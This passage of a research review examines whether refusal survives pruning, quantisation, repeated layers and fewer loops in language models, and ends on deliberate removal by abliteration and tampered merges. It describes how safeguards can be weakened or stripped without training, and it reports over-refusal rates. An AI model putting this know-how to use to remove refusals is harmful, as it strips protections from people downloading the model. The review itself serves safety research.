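One reason for doubt is that the sample text comes from books and web pages, which contain few requests for dangerous help and few refusals. A layer that writes to the refusal direction only on harmful requests would do almost nothing on such text, so it would get a low score.

A small change to the stream can also have a large effect. Suppose a layer adds an update at right angles to the stream and a tenth as long. The cosine similarity is then 1/√1.01, or 0.995, so the layer's Block Influence is only 0.005. If the update lies along the refusal direction, it may still cause the later layers to produce a refusal.

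Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that this kind of failure is possible. For any set of distinct questions and any score above zero, however small, they can construct a transformer that answers every question correctly but gets every one wrong when they remove its lowest-scoring layer. The later layers amplify that layer's small change, which the researchers call a snowball effect. The proof does not show that ordinary training produces such models.

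Experiments suggest that a layer's score sometimes fails to predict the damage from deleting it. Layer 16 of OLMo, an open-weight model, had a low score, but deleting it cut accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets. In three models, the correlation between a layer's score and the damage from deleting it ranged from moderate (−0.46) to very weak (−0.15). The score also reportedly gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. The correlations are more informative than this figure because matching exact ranks is a strict test, and a random ordering of 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time.

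The damage also depended on the task. With layer 14 deleted, OLMo lost about 41% of its accuracy on a mathematics dataset and about 1% on a coding dataset. Hinostroza and colleagues therefore recommend deleting each layer in turn and measuring the accuracy lost on the task of interest. None of their ten datasets tests refusal, so their results don't show whether some layers matter mainly for refusal.

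### Refusal in four pruned models

In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) pruned four chat models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters by Block Influence and measured six abilities before and after. They tested refusal with 200 XSTest prompts, 100 unsafe and 100 harmless.

Before pruning, the models refused between 66% and 97% of the unsafe prompts. After pruning, they refused between 29% and 51%.

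The researchers also calculated a balanced safety score, the average of the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. A model that refuses everything, nothing or at random scores 0.5. The pruned models kept 75% to 85% of their original scores, but only 29% to 64% after the researchers corrected for this baseline.

The corrected figure is the share of the gap between refusal rates on unsafe and harmless prompts that remains after pruning. If u is the refusal rate on unsafe prompts and b is the rate on harmless ones, the balanced score is 0.5 + (u − b)/2, so subtracting 0.5 leaves half the gap. The gaps in the table are calculated from the published scores and are approximate.

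| | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the original | 16 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| Layers removed (counting from 0) | 12, 13 | 13–16, 24–26 | 6, 20–22 | 8, 13 |
| Refusal gap before pruning (points) | 66 | 46 | 48 | 70 |
| Refusal gap after pruning (points) | 25 | 17 | 14 | 45 |
| Share of refusal gap kept (%) | 39 | 37 | 29 | 64 |
| Instruction-following kept (%) | 43 | 20 | 33 | 66 |
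| Valid structured output kept (%) | 6 | 4 | 21 | 49 |
| Mathematics kept (%) | 7 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Function calling kept (%) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

Function calling, which means naming the right software tool and giving it the right inputs, collapsed in every model, and so did mathematics. Refusal lasted better. In three of the four models, the surviving share of the gap was within 4 points of the surviving share of instruction-following. This fits the view that refusal is tied to general ability, though four small models aren't enough to confirm it.

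The results fit less well with the idea that refusal is concentrated about a third of the way through a model. Nearly all the deleted layers were deeper than that, but refusal fell sharply. SmolLM2 lost the layer closest to that depth, layer 6, and kept the smallest share of its gap. But it lost three other layers too, so this may be a coincidence.

Better sample text might not solve the problem. Dhoka and colleagues calculated Block Influence on 126 examples, including 21 from a safety set of harmful and harmless requests with the original model's own replies, and refusal still fell. But with so few safety examples in the average, this is only a weak test of whether safety data would help.

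Llama kept at least 75% of its uncorrected score on everything except mathematics after losing one layer, but scored no better than chance on five of the six abilities after losing four. The researchers chose the main cuts to cause damage they could still measure, so the table doesn't show what a cautious cut would do. It also covers only one way of choosing which layers to remove.

### What a lower refusal rate means in a damaged model

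Dhoka and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of 27 stock phrases. One of them labelled 240 replies by hand, without knowing which model had written each. The phrase matching agreed with 92% of these labels and caught 88% of the refusals, so it undercounts refusals slightly, but not by enough to explain the fall.

They didn't judge whether the replies that weren't refusals were harmful. Some of those replies could be broken text, because the models were badly damaged. The pruned Llama wrote readable structured data for only 10% of the prompts that asked for it, and the pruned Qwen wrote no readable function calls.

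Broken text can't be the only explanation, because the pruned models still refused unsafe prompts more often than harmless ones. A model that produced only gibberish would have refused almost no prompts of either kind. But the two refusal rates don't show how many of the other replies were useful to someone with bad intentions.

Fluent text doesn't prove that an answer is useful either. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that deleting layers often made models repeat themselves. But deleting some layers of its Qwen and Llama models sharply reduced performance on mathematics and code while leaving the text largely intact. Deleting one layer of Mistral made the model ramble after giving a valid answer. A safety test that checks only for repetition could dismiss that reply as broken.

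In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) report a sharp drop in what they call genuine refusal after pruning models that handle both images and text. Their test pairs each harmful input with a similar harmless one. They also found that zeroing half the weights in the vision parts of a model reduced its accuracy more than rounding them to 4 bits.

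How much a lost refusal matters depends on how much skill the request takes. A damaged model may still write insults well, but these pruned models had probably lost the reasoning needed to work out quantities for a chemical synthesis. A larger model that lost its refusals but kept its skills would be more worrying. Gromov and colleagues showed that large models can lose many layers and still do well on knowledge tests, but they didn't measure refusal.

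### Healing can restore refusal or reduce it further

Dhoka and colleagues healed each pruned model on examples of the abilities they were testing. The original model wrote the answers, including refusals of harmful requests. Each healing run used a million tokens, drawn equally from six datasets in the simplest version.

Healing restored the balanced safety score to at least 96% of its original value in all four models. But healing is training, so this recovery does not show that refusal survives pruning. Healing also brought back the original Qwen model's tendency to refuse harmless prompts. It refused 51% of them before pruning and 59% after healing.

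In another version, a planning program chose a mixture with no safety examples for Qwen. The healed model refused only 6% of harmless prompts, but its refusals of unsafe prompts fell to 50%, from 97% in the original. Its balanced score was almost unchanged because the gain on harmless prompts offset the loss on unsafe ones. Someone downloading the model could not tell from that score alone that it had lost nearly half its refusals of unsafe prompts.

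SmolLM2 showed the same trade-off. It refused 75% of unsafe prompts and 21% of harmless ones with equal shares, compared with 43% and 8% with one of the planned mixtures. More training didn't reliably fix over-refusal either. Qwen still refused 52% of harmless prompts after about 4.5 million tokens.

Gromov and colleagues healed their models on general web text, a common choice that contains no deliberate safety examples. The Qwen result suggests that refusal may recover only partly when safety examples are missing. But even without them, Qwen was healed on a chat model's replies, so web text could have a different effect.

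### Cuts that make a model refuse more

Weight pruning can also weaken refusal, as Wei and colleagues showed with Llama 2's chat models. Pruning a model to make it smaller carries a similar risk. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) compared two methods at a pruning ratio of 30% and found that sparing the circuits important for safety gave refusal rates up to 50% higher with the same amount of compute.

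Some weights seem to reduce refusal, so removing them could make a model safer. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) found that, in pruned vision-language models, a few neurons contribute a great deal to safety and certain others reduce it.

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, did this without gradients. They ran the model on its own safe and unsafe replies and scored each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of the signals reaching it. They then gradually removed weights that scored much higher on unsafe replies than on safe ones, stopping at about 3% of the model. They searched over several orders of removal, comparing how well each pruned version predicted safe and unsafe replies.

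After pruning, Mistral-7B's refusal rate on HarmBench rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. The table gives the other results before and after pruning. Utility is the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness.

| Model | Unsafe answers (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8 → 1.2 | 22.7 → 46.0 | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-7B, rounded to 8 bits | 20.7 → 3.8 | 21.0 → 41.0 | 8.13 → 7.13 |
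| Mistral-Nemo | 24.2 → 4.3 | 17.7 → 25.3 | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.8 → 3.8 | 16.3 → 24.3 | 8.90 → 8.06 |

Pruning improved safety but doubled Mistral-7B's over-refusal. Its refusal rate on HarmBench rose by 37.5 points while unsafe answers fell by only 21.6, so roughly 16 points of the extra refusals replaced replies that the classifier hadn't labeled unsafe. Over-refusal increased less in the two larger models, but they also lost about a point of utility. The results also depended on which weights the team removed. When it removed 3% in a single uniform pass, Mistral-7B's utility fell to 2.70 and the model still gave unsafe answers 11.2% of the time.

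Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, needed a far smaller cut, but they used gradients to choose it. For each weight w they calculated

score = w × ∂L/∂w

where L measures how unlikely the model finds a harmful reply. Setting w to zero changes L by roughly minus this score, so removing a weight with a large negative score makes the harmful reply less likely. They zeroed such weights unless ordinary tasks also needed them. This still counts as a gradient-free weight edit, because the gradients only selected the weights.

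Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model of 8 billion, was often enough to make the models refuse jailbreaks again. One of these jailbreaks starts the model's reply with the opening words of a harmful answer. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the pruned models often produced incoherent text instead of a usable harmful answer. Removing a similar number of random weights didn't have this effect.

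The method therefore seems both to strengthen refusal and to disrupt the process that writes the harmful answer. When the weights were chosen using one kind of harm, such as malware, the method also reduced other kinds. The models mostly kept their general ability, but they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice.

The pruned models retained the knowledge. They could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks, and fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored their ability to answer them. This pruning could make a model safer for people who download it in good faith, but someone willing to fine-tune it can undo most of the benefit.

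Garbled text can also distort these methods' results. *Imprint Reader* (2026) counts garbled replies separately. It used gradients to choose 0.5% of Qwen3-14B's weights and raised the model's refusal rate from 57.9% to 64.1%, with almost no garbled replies. Two existing pruning methods produced many garbled replies in the same test.

### Rounding the weights

Quantisation affects far more downloads than pruning because most reposted models are compressed copies. A typical model stores each weight in 16 bits. Within each small group of weights, rounding to 8 bits leaves 256 possible values per weight, and rounding to 4 bits leaves 16.

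If a group of weights ranges from −0.08 to +0.08, rounding to 256 evenly spaced values (8 bits) moves each weight by at most 0.0003, while rounding to 16 values (4 bits) can move it by as much as 0.005. Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually changes a weight by no more than 0.002, so the rounding error at 4 bits can be larger than the change that taught the model to refuse.

Refusal can survive rounding because the errors go in both directions and partly cancel when a layer adds up thousands of weighted signals, whereas the changes from refusal training reinforce each other. How well this holds in practice depends on the model and the rounding method.

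*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) has the widest comparison, covering six models from four families. It includes several levels of precision in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, and two 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, that use sample text to limit the damage from rounding. A judge model identified the refusals.

| Format | Models tested | Largest change in refusal rate (points) |
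|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8-bit (Q8_0) | 4 | 2.6 |
| GGUF, 6-bit (Q6_K) | 6 | 1.8 |
| GGUF, 5-bit (Q5_K_M) | 6 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 3-bit (Q3_K_S) | 6 | 8.2 |
| GGUF, 2-bit (Q2_K) | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 51.4 |

GGUF models kept nearly all their refusals down to 4 bits, but AWQ and GPTQ models did much worse at a similar precision. Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ models lost between 12 and 68 points on the paper's main refusal measure. The quality of their text stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, so a developer who checked only quality would have missed the loss.

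The largest refusal losses may not be entirely due to rounding. Llama 3.2 1B lost 62 points of refusal with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ, but its text-quality score rose by more than 8 points both times, and rounding alone shouldn't improve a model that much. The paper combines earlier GGUF tests with newer tests of the other formats, so a difference in software or settings may explain part of the gap. A second judge model agreed with the first on 90% of a large sample, which makes a judging error less likely but doesn't rule out a difference in how the models were run.

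Kadadekar also looked for the cause inside the models. The refusal direction had barely moved, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to the original in every AWQ and GPTQ model. Neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this didn't predict which models would lose their refusals. A rounded model may therefore stop refusing even if its refusal direction is intact.

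Other measurements of GPTQ show smaller losses. Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, gave 450 harmful medical requests to five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found no measurable loss of refusal at 8 bits. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 37.3% to 30.7%, although its scores on medical exam questions fell by less than 2%. Llama-3.1-8B refused slightly more than before, which may be an error in the keyword matching. Refusal rates at full precision ranged from 10% to 75% across the models, a much larger difference than rounding caused.

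They also summarise two studies from 2025. Chen and colleagues found that several rounding methods weakened safety training at both 8 and 4 bits. Kharinaev and colleagues tested 66 rounded versions of four models and found that no method was consistently the safest. More rounding doesn't always weaken safety further. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression sometimes strengthened refusal.

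Small models are more likely to break when their weights are rounded to 4 bits, which makes their refusal rates hard to interpret. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and used a judge model to count how many requests the models fulfilled. The paper reports AWQ, a quantization method, separately from the plain 4-bit version.

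| Version | Qwen3-4B: requests fulfilled (%) | Qwen3-1.7B: requests fulfilled (%) | Qwen3-1.7B: incoherent replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (16-bit) | 14.7 | 56.7 | 3.1 |
| 8-bit | 13.3 | 59.8 | 3.8 |
| AWQ | 11.0 | 60.2 | 7.6 |
| Plain 4-bit | 19.0 | 77.6 | 42.0 |

At 4 bits, the smaller model fulfilled 20.9 percentage points more requests, but 42% of its replies were incoherent. At most 58% of its replies could therefore have been both coherent and compliant, compared with at least 53.6% for the original model. That share rose by at most 4.4 points and may not have risen at all. The team counted a reply as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats, so an incoherent reply could still contain something harmful.

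The larger model stayed coherent, so its rise from 14.7% to 19.0% is easier to interpret, but that is a difference of 13 prompts out of 300 in a single run without error estimates. With a different judge and 426 prompts, the same model fulfilled 36% of requests at full precision and 44% at 4 bits. Both tests suggest some loss of refusal, but the choice of judge affected the rates more than the rounding did.

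The average refusal rate can also stay steady while individual answers change. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) rounded the model's temporary memory of the conversation, not its weights. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4%, but the model answered 20% of the requests it had previously refused and refused others it had previously answered. Rounding the weights could have the same effect, and average refusal rates wouldn't show it.

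## Does refusal survive when layers are repeated or two models are interleaved?

Nobody seems to have measured this directly. Two searches of arXiv turned up no study of refusal in models whose layers were stacked without further training. Hobbyists may have posted such tests on forums or community leaderboards, which the searches didn't cover. The closest experiment used models designed to run the same layers several times. Some refused much less when those layers ran fewer times than in training.

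### Goliath-120B

Goliath-120B combines Xwin and Euryale, two fine-tunes of Llama 2 70B with 80 layers each. It came out on 10 November 2023, according to OpenRouter's *Goliath 120B* page. The model card by its maker, alpindale, in *Goliath 120B*, lists nine ranges of layers, which run in this order (counting from 0):

```
Xwin 0–15  → Euryale 8–23  → Xwin 17–31 → Euryale 25–39 → Xwin 33–47
           → Euryale 41–55 → Xwin 49–63 → Euryale 57–71 → Xwin 65–79
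```

The model card lists the first range as "0, 16", but mergekit excludes the end number, so the total is 137 layers. This fits the published size of 118 billion parameters.

At each of the eight joins, the signal moves to the other model and goes back seven or eight layers. For example, layer 15 of Xwin passes its output to layer 8 of Euryale instead of layer 16 of Xwin. Of the 80 positions in the original stack, 57 run twice, once with each parent's weights. Xwin alone supplies the first eight and last eight positions.

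alpindale expected Goliath to work best with the Vicuna prompt format because of those end layers. Refusal might follow Xwin for the same reason, but the card has no safety results, and its benchmark section contains only "Coming soon". Even so, *miquliz 120b GGUF* reused Goliath's layer ranges with two other 70B models.

### RYS-XLarge

*LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) describes a simpler experiment that Goliath prompted. Ng made one model repeat some of its own layers (RYS, for "Repeat Your Self") instead of mixing two models.

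The search covered all 3,240 ways of repeating one unbroken block in the 80-layer Qwen2-72B. Each version answered a few very hard arithmetic questions and predicted how strongly people would feel certain emotions in described situations. The best version repeated layers 45 to 51. Ng then applied the same change to calme-2.1-qwen2-72b, a fine-tune of Qwen2-72B:

```
0–44 → 45–51 → 45–51 again → 52–79
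```

The resulting model has 87 layers and 78 billion parameters. In the model card, posted under the username dnhkng, Ng states that no weights were modified. The card gives changes in benchmark scores as percentages of the parent's scores, so the parent's scores below are calculated from those changes.

| Test | Parent | RYS-XLarge |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.6 | 80.0 |
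| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 57.3 | 58.8 |
| MATH, hardest level | 36.0 | 39.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.4 | 17.9 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 20.1 | 23.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 49.0 | 49.2 |
| Average | 43.6 | 44.8 |

The gain was modest, but it put the model at the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard. It is fairly credible, because Ng chose the block without using any of these six tests.

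Only IFEval, which tests instruction-following, fell among the six benchmarks. It may be the most relevant of the six to safety, because when Dhoka and colleagues pruned layers, refusal and instruction-following declined by similar amounts in three of their four models. But a fall of 1.7 points is small, and the two abilities may not change together when layers are added.

Ng chatted with many of the rejected versions, whose repeated layers were badly chosen, and found that some got stuck in loops. One wrote "Let's act like cowboys! Yeehaw!" and then produced pages of "hahaha". Repeating layers can evidently change a model's behavior as well as its skill, and a search that scores only numerical answers could miss a change in refusal.

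### Newer models

Ng (2026), in *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, repeated the search on Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers. This time it included combinations of several blocks and single layers run up to eight times. The 397 most promising versions then took a larger test of 120 arithmetic questions and 139 emotional scenarios. Four of them offered the best trade-offs between size and score:

| Layers run twice | Extra layers | Arithmetic gain (points) | Emotion gain (points) |
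|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | 1.8 | 9.5 |
| 31–33 | 3 | 2.1 | 9.7 |
| 30–34 | 5 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| 26–33 | 8 | 2.8 | 10.1 |

These gains are probably a little too high, because the same questions were used to choose the best configurations and to measure them. The smaller tests were also noisy. On a set of only 16 emotional scenarios, repeating a single layer never raised the score by more than 1.3 points, but repeating layer 33 raised it by 9.5 points on the larger set.

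Ng thinks the results support the idea that middle layers form circuits, groups of layers that work only as a unit. This idea was based on the finding that repeating a single layer of Qwen2-72B almost always made the model worse. In Qwen3.5-27B, however, repeating layer 33 alone gave 87% of the largest combined gain, which is hard to explain if layers work only in groups.

Neither post reports a refusal test. Such edits could still become common, because searching for them requires only running the model. *One Layer, +12%*, from Austin's Nerdy Things, describes a hobbyist's scan of 667 configurations of a small model. Software can also run the same stored layers twice, so a user can repeat layers without creating a new weight file.

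### Why rearranged models still work

Ng was surprised that Goliath worked, because during training no layer had ever received the output of a later one. Lad and colleagues tested a small version of this by swapping two neighbouring layers, so that layer 10, for example, received layer 11's output. In the middle of the GPT-2 and Pythia models they used, a swap did less damage than deleting a layer.

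The residual stream helps to explain why. If neighbouring layers f and g run in the usual order, the result is

h + f(h) + g(h + f(h))

Swapping them gives

h + g(h) + f(h + g(h))

If each update is small compared with h, f and g compute nearly the same updates in either order, so the two sums are close. Running f twice gives h + f(h) + f(h + f(h)), which by the same reasoning is close to h + 2f(h). This approximation suggests that a model can keep working when a layer is repeated, but that the layer's effect might double.

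Goliath is a more drastic change than a swap because it jumps back seven or eight layers, eight times. But its parents are much larger than the models Lad and colleagues tested, which had at most 6.9 billion parameters and 48 layers. That may help, because models with more layers tolerated the edits better. Both Goliath and RYS-XLarge also keep the fragile first and last layers in their usual order. In Qwen2-72B, repeating the first layers or almost any of the last 20 made arithmetic worse.

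*LLM Neuroanatomy II* provides some further evidence that middle layers share a format. In most layers of Qwen3.5-27B, a sentence and its translation had more similar activations than two different sentences in the same language, but the comparison used only four short texts.

Refusal may still not survive, because the predictions an edit changes may not be spread evenly. Safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, according to a 2025 study by Qi and colleagues. An edit could preserve 95% of predictions and still remove many refusals if the other 5% included those opening tokens.

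### Depth up-scaling trains the model after stacking

Companies and researchers also enlarge models by adding layers, but they usually train the result. SOLAR is the best-known example of this method, called depth up-scaling. Cao, Wang and Aletras (2025), in *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling*, recreated SOLAR's design with the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. They stacked layers 0 to 23 and then layers 8 to 31, and trained all 48 layers.

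Later methods add layers without initially changing the model's answers. LLaMA PRO inserts copies of existing layers but sets the copies' output matrices to zero, so they add nothing to the residual stream at first. Training then changes only the new layers. Cao and colleagues also start their new layers at zero output, but build each one from two neighbouring layers, matching neurons with similar functions before averaging them.

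An expansion like this can't affect refusal until training begins. After that, freezing the original layers protects refusal only to a limited extent. When Wei and colleagues froze nearly half of a model's weights, fine-tuning the rest still removed most of its refusals.

Stacking matters less for safety if refusal training comes afterwards, because the model then learns to refuse with its new layer order. That seems to be the case for the model in *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026), which the Korean telecoms company KT trained from scratch at 8B parameters, expanded to 11.5B and then post-trained. Hobbyists usually stack finished chat models instead.

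The top four models on the Open LLM Leaderboard in early 2026 all descended from RYS-XLarge, but their makers had trained them further, so testing them wouldn't isolate the effect of the repeated layers.

### Running fewer loops

A recurrent-depth model is designed to run one block of layers several times:

h_(k+1) = f(h_k, x)

Here x is the input, and h_k is the model's internal state after k loops, or passes through the same block f. Users can choose the number of loops when they run the model, and fewer loops take less compute and time.

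*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) tested how running fewer loops affects safety. Most of the tests used Ouro models, which repeat their whole stack of layers and were trained with four loops. They come in two sizes, each with a "Thinking" version that has extra reasoning training. The team gave each model 260 harmful and 200 harmless requests. A judge model, combined with a check for stock refusal phrases, labelled the replies. Because fewer loops can produce broken text, the team excluded replies with too much repetition before calculating the safety rates.

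| Model and number of loops | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Harmful requests helped with (%) | School maths solved (%) | Replies to harmful requests kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, 4 | 88.7 | 15.0 | 7.9 | 78.3 | 92.3 |
| Ouro-1.4B, 3 | 84.6 | 12.0 | 11.7 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| Ouro-1.4B, 2 | 71.6 | 15.1 | 23.6 | 70.0 | 88.1 |
| Ouro-1.4B, 1 | 66.4 | 40.0 | 27.0 | 43.3 | 58.5 |
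| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, 4 | 87.3 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 77.5 | 100.0 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, 3 | 85.7 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 79.2 | 99.6 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, 2 | 70.5 | 6.2 | 20.5 | 69.2 | 99.2 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, 1 | 30.6 | 17.3 | 62.2 | 30.8 | 37.7 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, 4 | 88.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, 3 | 88.1 | 6.5 | 3.8 | 78.3 | 100.0 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, 2 | 86.2 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 78.3 | 100.0 |
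| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, 1 | 59.6 | 13.3 | 34.4 | 51.7 | 96.2 |

With two loops instead of four, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 89% of its mathematical accuracy but helped with harmful requests more than five times as often. Almost all of its replies were coherent, so broken text doesn't explain the change. In a separate run with shortened replies, the ordinary 2.6B model helped with 11.7% of harmful requests at three loops and 36.1% at one.

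The larger Thinking model kept refusing much more reliably when it ran fewer loops. At two loops it helped with only about five more of the 260 harmful requests than at four. Its refusals fell sharply only at one loop, where its mathematics also got worse. At one loop, the difference between the share of refusals kept and the share of mathematical performance kept was statistically clear only in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, although Azizi and colleagues describe refusal as the first ability these models lose.

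They also tested Huginn-0125, which repeats only its middle block and was trained with an average of 32 loops. The released version had little safety behaviour, so the team first gave it standard safety training. It then helped with 3.1% of harmful requests at both 32 and 16 loops and 4.0% at 8, so removing three-quarters of the loops had hardly any effect on this measure. At 4 loops, it helped with 19.4%.

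After a single loop, a simple classifier using only the models' internal state could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, scoring a random harmful request above a random harmless one at least 96% of the time. The refusal direction took longer to form. After one loop, its cosine similarity to the final direction was 0.41 in Ouro-1.4B, 0.49 in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and 0.84 in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the model that kept most of its refusals.

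Azizi and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on this direction, but the evidence varies by model. Removing it at four loops cut Ouro-1.4B's refusal rate from 95% to 13%, but the rates for the two Thinking models fell only from 98% to 75% and from 95% to 89%. Adding it back at one loop made Ouro-1.4B-Thinking better at separating harmful from harmless requests. In the other two models, it raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests about equally.

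The problem was smaller when the models were trained differently. Ouro-1.4B was trained to refuse in three ways: by correcting only its final output, by correcting a weighted mixture of the outputs from all the loops, or by correcting the output after a randomly chosen loop. All three versions helped with fewer than 1% of harmful requests when run for one loop, but the first two refused 86.5% and 92.6% of harmless requests, compared with 58.5% for the third. With random-loop training, Huginn helped with at most 4% of harmful requests at every loop count tested.

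### How far the result applies to repeated layers

The study shows that running layers a different number of times can change refusal even when every weight stays the same. This is relevant to layer duplication, which also leaves the weights unchanged, but there are two large differences.

Ouro and Huginn were trained to use their own output as input, while an ordinary model's layers were trained to run once, in a fixed order, so an ordinary model may respond quite differently. For comparison, Azizi and colleagues removed two of the 28 layers from Qwen3-1.7B. The pruned model kept 89% of the gap between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests but only 62% of its mathematical performance, whereas Ouro-1.4B-Thinking showed the opposite pattern. However, only 35% of the pruned model's replies to harmful requests were coherent.

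Second, the experiment ran the models for fewer loops than in training, whereas duplication adds passes that training never included. A closer comparison would run Ouro for five or six loops. The extra loops might change little, because refusals of harmful requests rose by only 0.4 to 4.1 points between the third loop and the fourth, and the refusal direction had almost stopped moving by then.

### Three predictions for repeated layers

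Repeating layers could strengthen refusal, weaken it or leave it unchanged. Suppose a block of layers normally raises the signal along the refusal direction from 0 to 8. If it adds the same amount each time, a second pass raises the signal to 16, and the model should refuse more harmful requests and probably more harmless ones. If the block instead moves the signal 80% of the way towards 10, a second pass raises it only to 9.6, and refusal should barely change.

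Repeating layers could weaken refusal even if the refusal signal grows, because each layer rescales its input vector to a standard size before using it. If the refusal signal is 3 and the whole vector has length 10, the signal's share is 30%. If a second pass through the same layers raises the signal to 4 and the length to 16, the share falls to 25%.

Evidence from one multilingual model suggests that repeating middle layers would change refusal little. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that the model detects harm in its middle layers, while the changes that accompany refusal grow towards the end. When the researchers strengthened the harm signal at layer 10, the effect faded within about two layers and had disappeared by the output at layer 18. Repeating a middle block might add a similarly short-lived signal. Repeating late layers could affect refusal more, but it also did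 the most damage to Qwen2-72B's arithmetic.

Repeating a single well-chosen middle block, as in RYS-XLarge, therefore seems most likely to change refusal little. Goliath is harder to predict, because its parent models may have learned to refuse in different ways. When Zong and colleagues transplanted some of a refusing model's layers into another model, often only some of its refusals carried over.

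An experiment could decide between the three predictions with little new work, because *LLM Neuroanatomy II* links to versions of Qwen3.5-27B with one, three, five and eight repeated layers. Researchers could give these and the original the same harmful and harmless requests, exclude incoherent replies, and measure the refusal signal before and after the second pass through the repeated layers. Detecting a fall in refusals from 90% to 85% would take roughly 700 harmful requests per model. Because the four published versions all repeat layers from the same region, researchers should also test a block of fixed length at different positions in the stack, running it three or four times.

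Testing Goliath's design requires separating the effect of repetition from the effect of mixing two models. Researchers could start with two fine-tunes of the same base, A, which refuses harmful requests, and B, which doesn't. Using Goliath's nine layer ranges, they could build one merge with A in Xwin's place and B in Euryale's, a second with the roles reversed, and a third with A in both places. Comparing the third merge with the original A would show the effect of repetition alone. If the first merge refused far more often than the second, the parent that supplies the first and last layers would probably matter most.

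## Can refusal be removed on purpose without training?

Researchers have been able to remove refusal without training in nearly every open-weight model they have tried. The main method is directional ablation, or abliteration, which changes a model's weights so that its layers can no longer write to the refusal direction. The model still processes a harmful request much as before, but the signal that normally leads to a refusal is missing.

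*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on three chat models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Refusals of 550 harmful questions fell from 93–100% to 14–21%, while scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by at most 1.6 points. Size seems to offer little protection. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026), refusal in a 320-billion-parameter model fell by 41 to 89 points on seven benchmarks with no detected loss of ability, though the model still refused some requests in a few categories after every edit.

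Someone can also tamper with a model that other people will later merge. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), merges of tampered models gave harmful answers to 72–85% of requests, compared with 2–24% for merges of the untouched models. However, some of the tampered models were already less safe before merging.

### Safety training that starts in pretraining

Safety pretraining changes the pretraining text instead of relying only on later refusal training, in the hope that caution becomes part of how the model handles a topic. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested whether this makes refusal harder to remove. They used six versions of SmolLM2-1.7B that an earlier project had pretrained on different data, the standard SmolLM2, and three larger models. Each model answered the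 same 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts with and without ablation, and ChatGPT5 judged which replies were refusals. The ablation changed each model's activations as it ran and left the stored weights unchanged.

| Version of SmolLM2-1.7B | Refusal of harmful prompts after ablation |
|---|---|
| Standard model | Fell sharply |
| Pretrained on unfiltered text | Fell |
| Pretrained only on text rated safe | Fell |
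| Safe text, plus unsafe text rewritten as educational or cautionary | Fell a lot, from the highest starting level |
| Safe and rewritten text, plus tags marking harmful content | Stayed high, with a small fall |
| Safe and rewritten text, plus examples of refusals | Fell less than without the refusals |
| All of these combined | Stayed high, with the smallest fall of the six pretrained versions |

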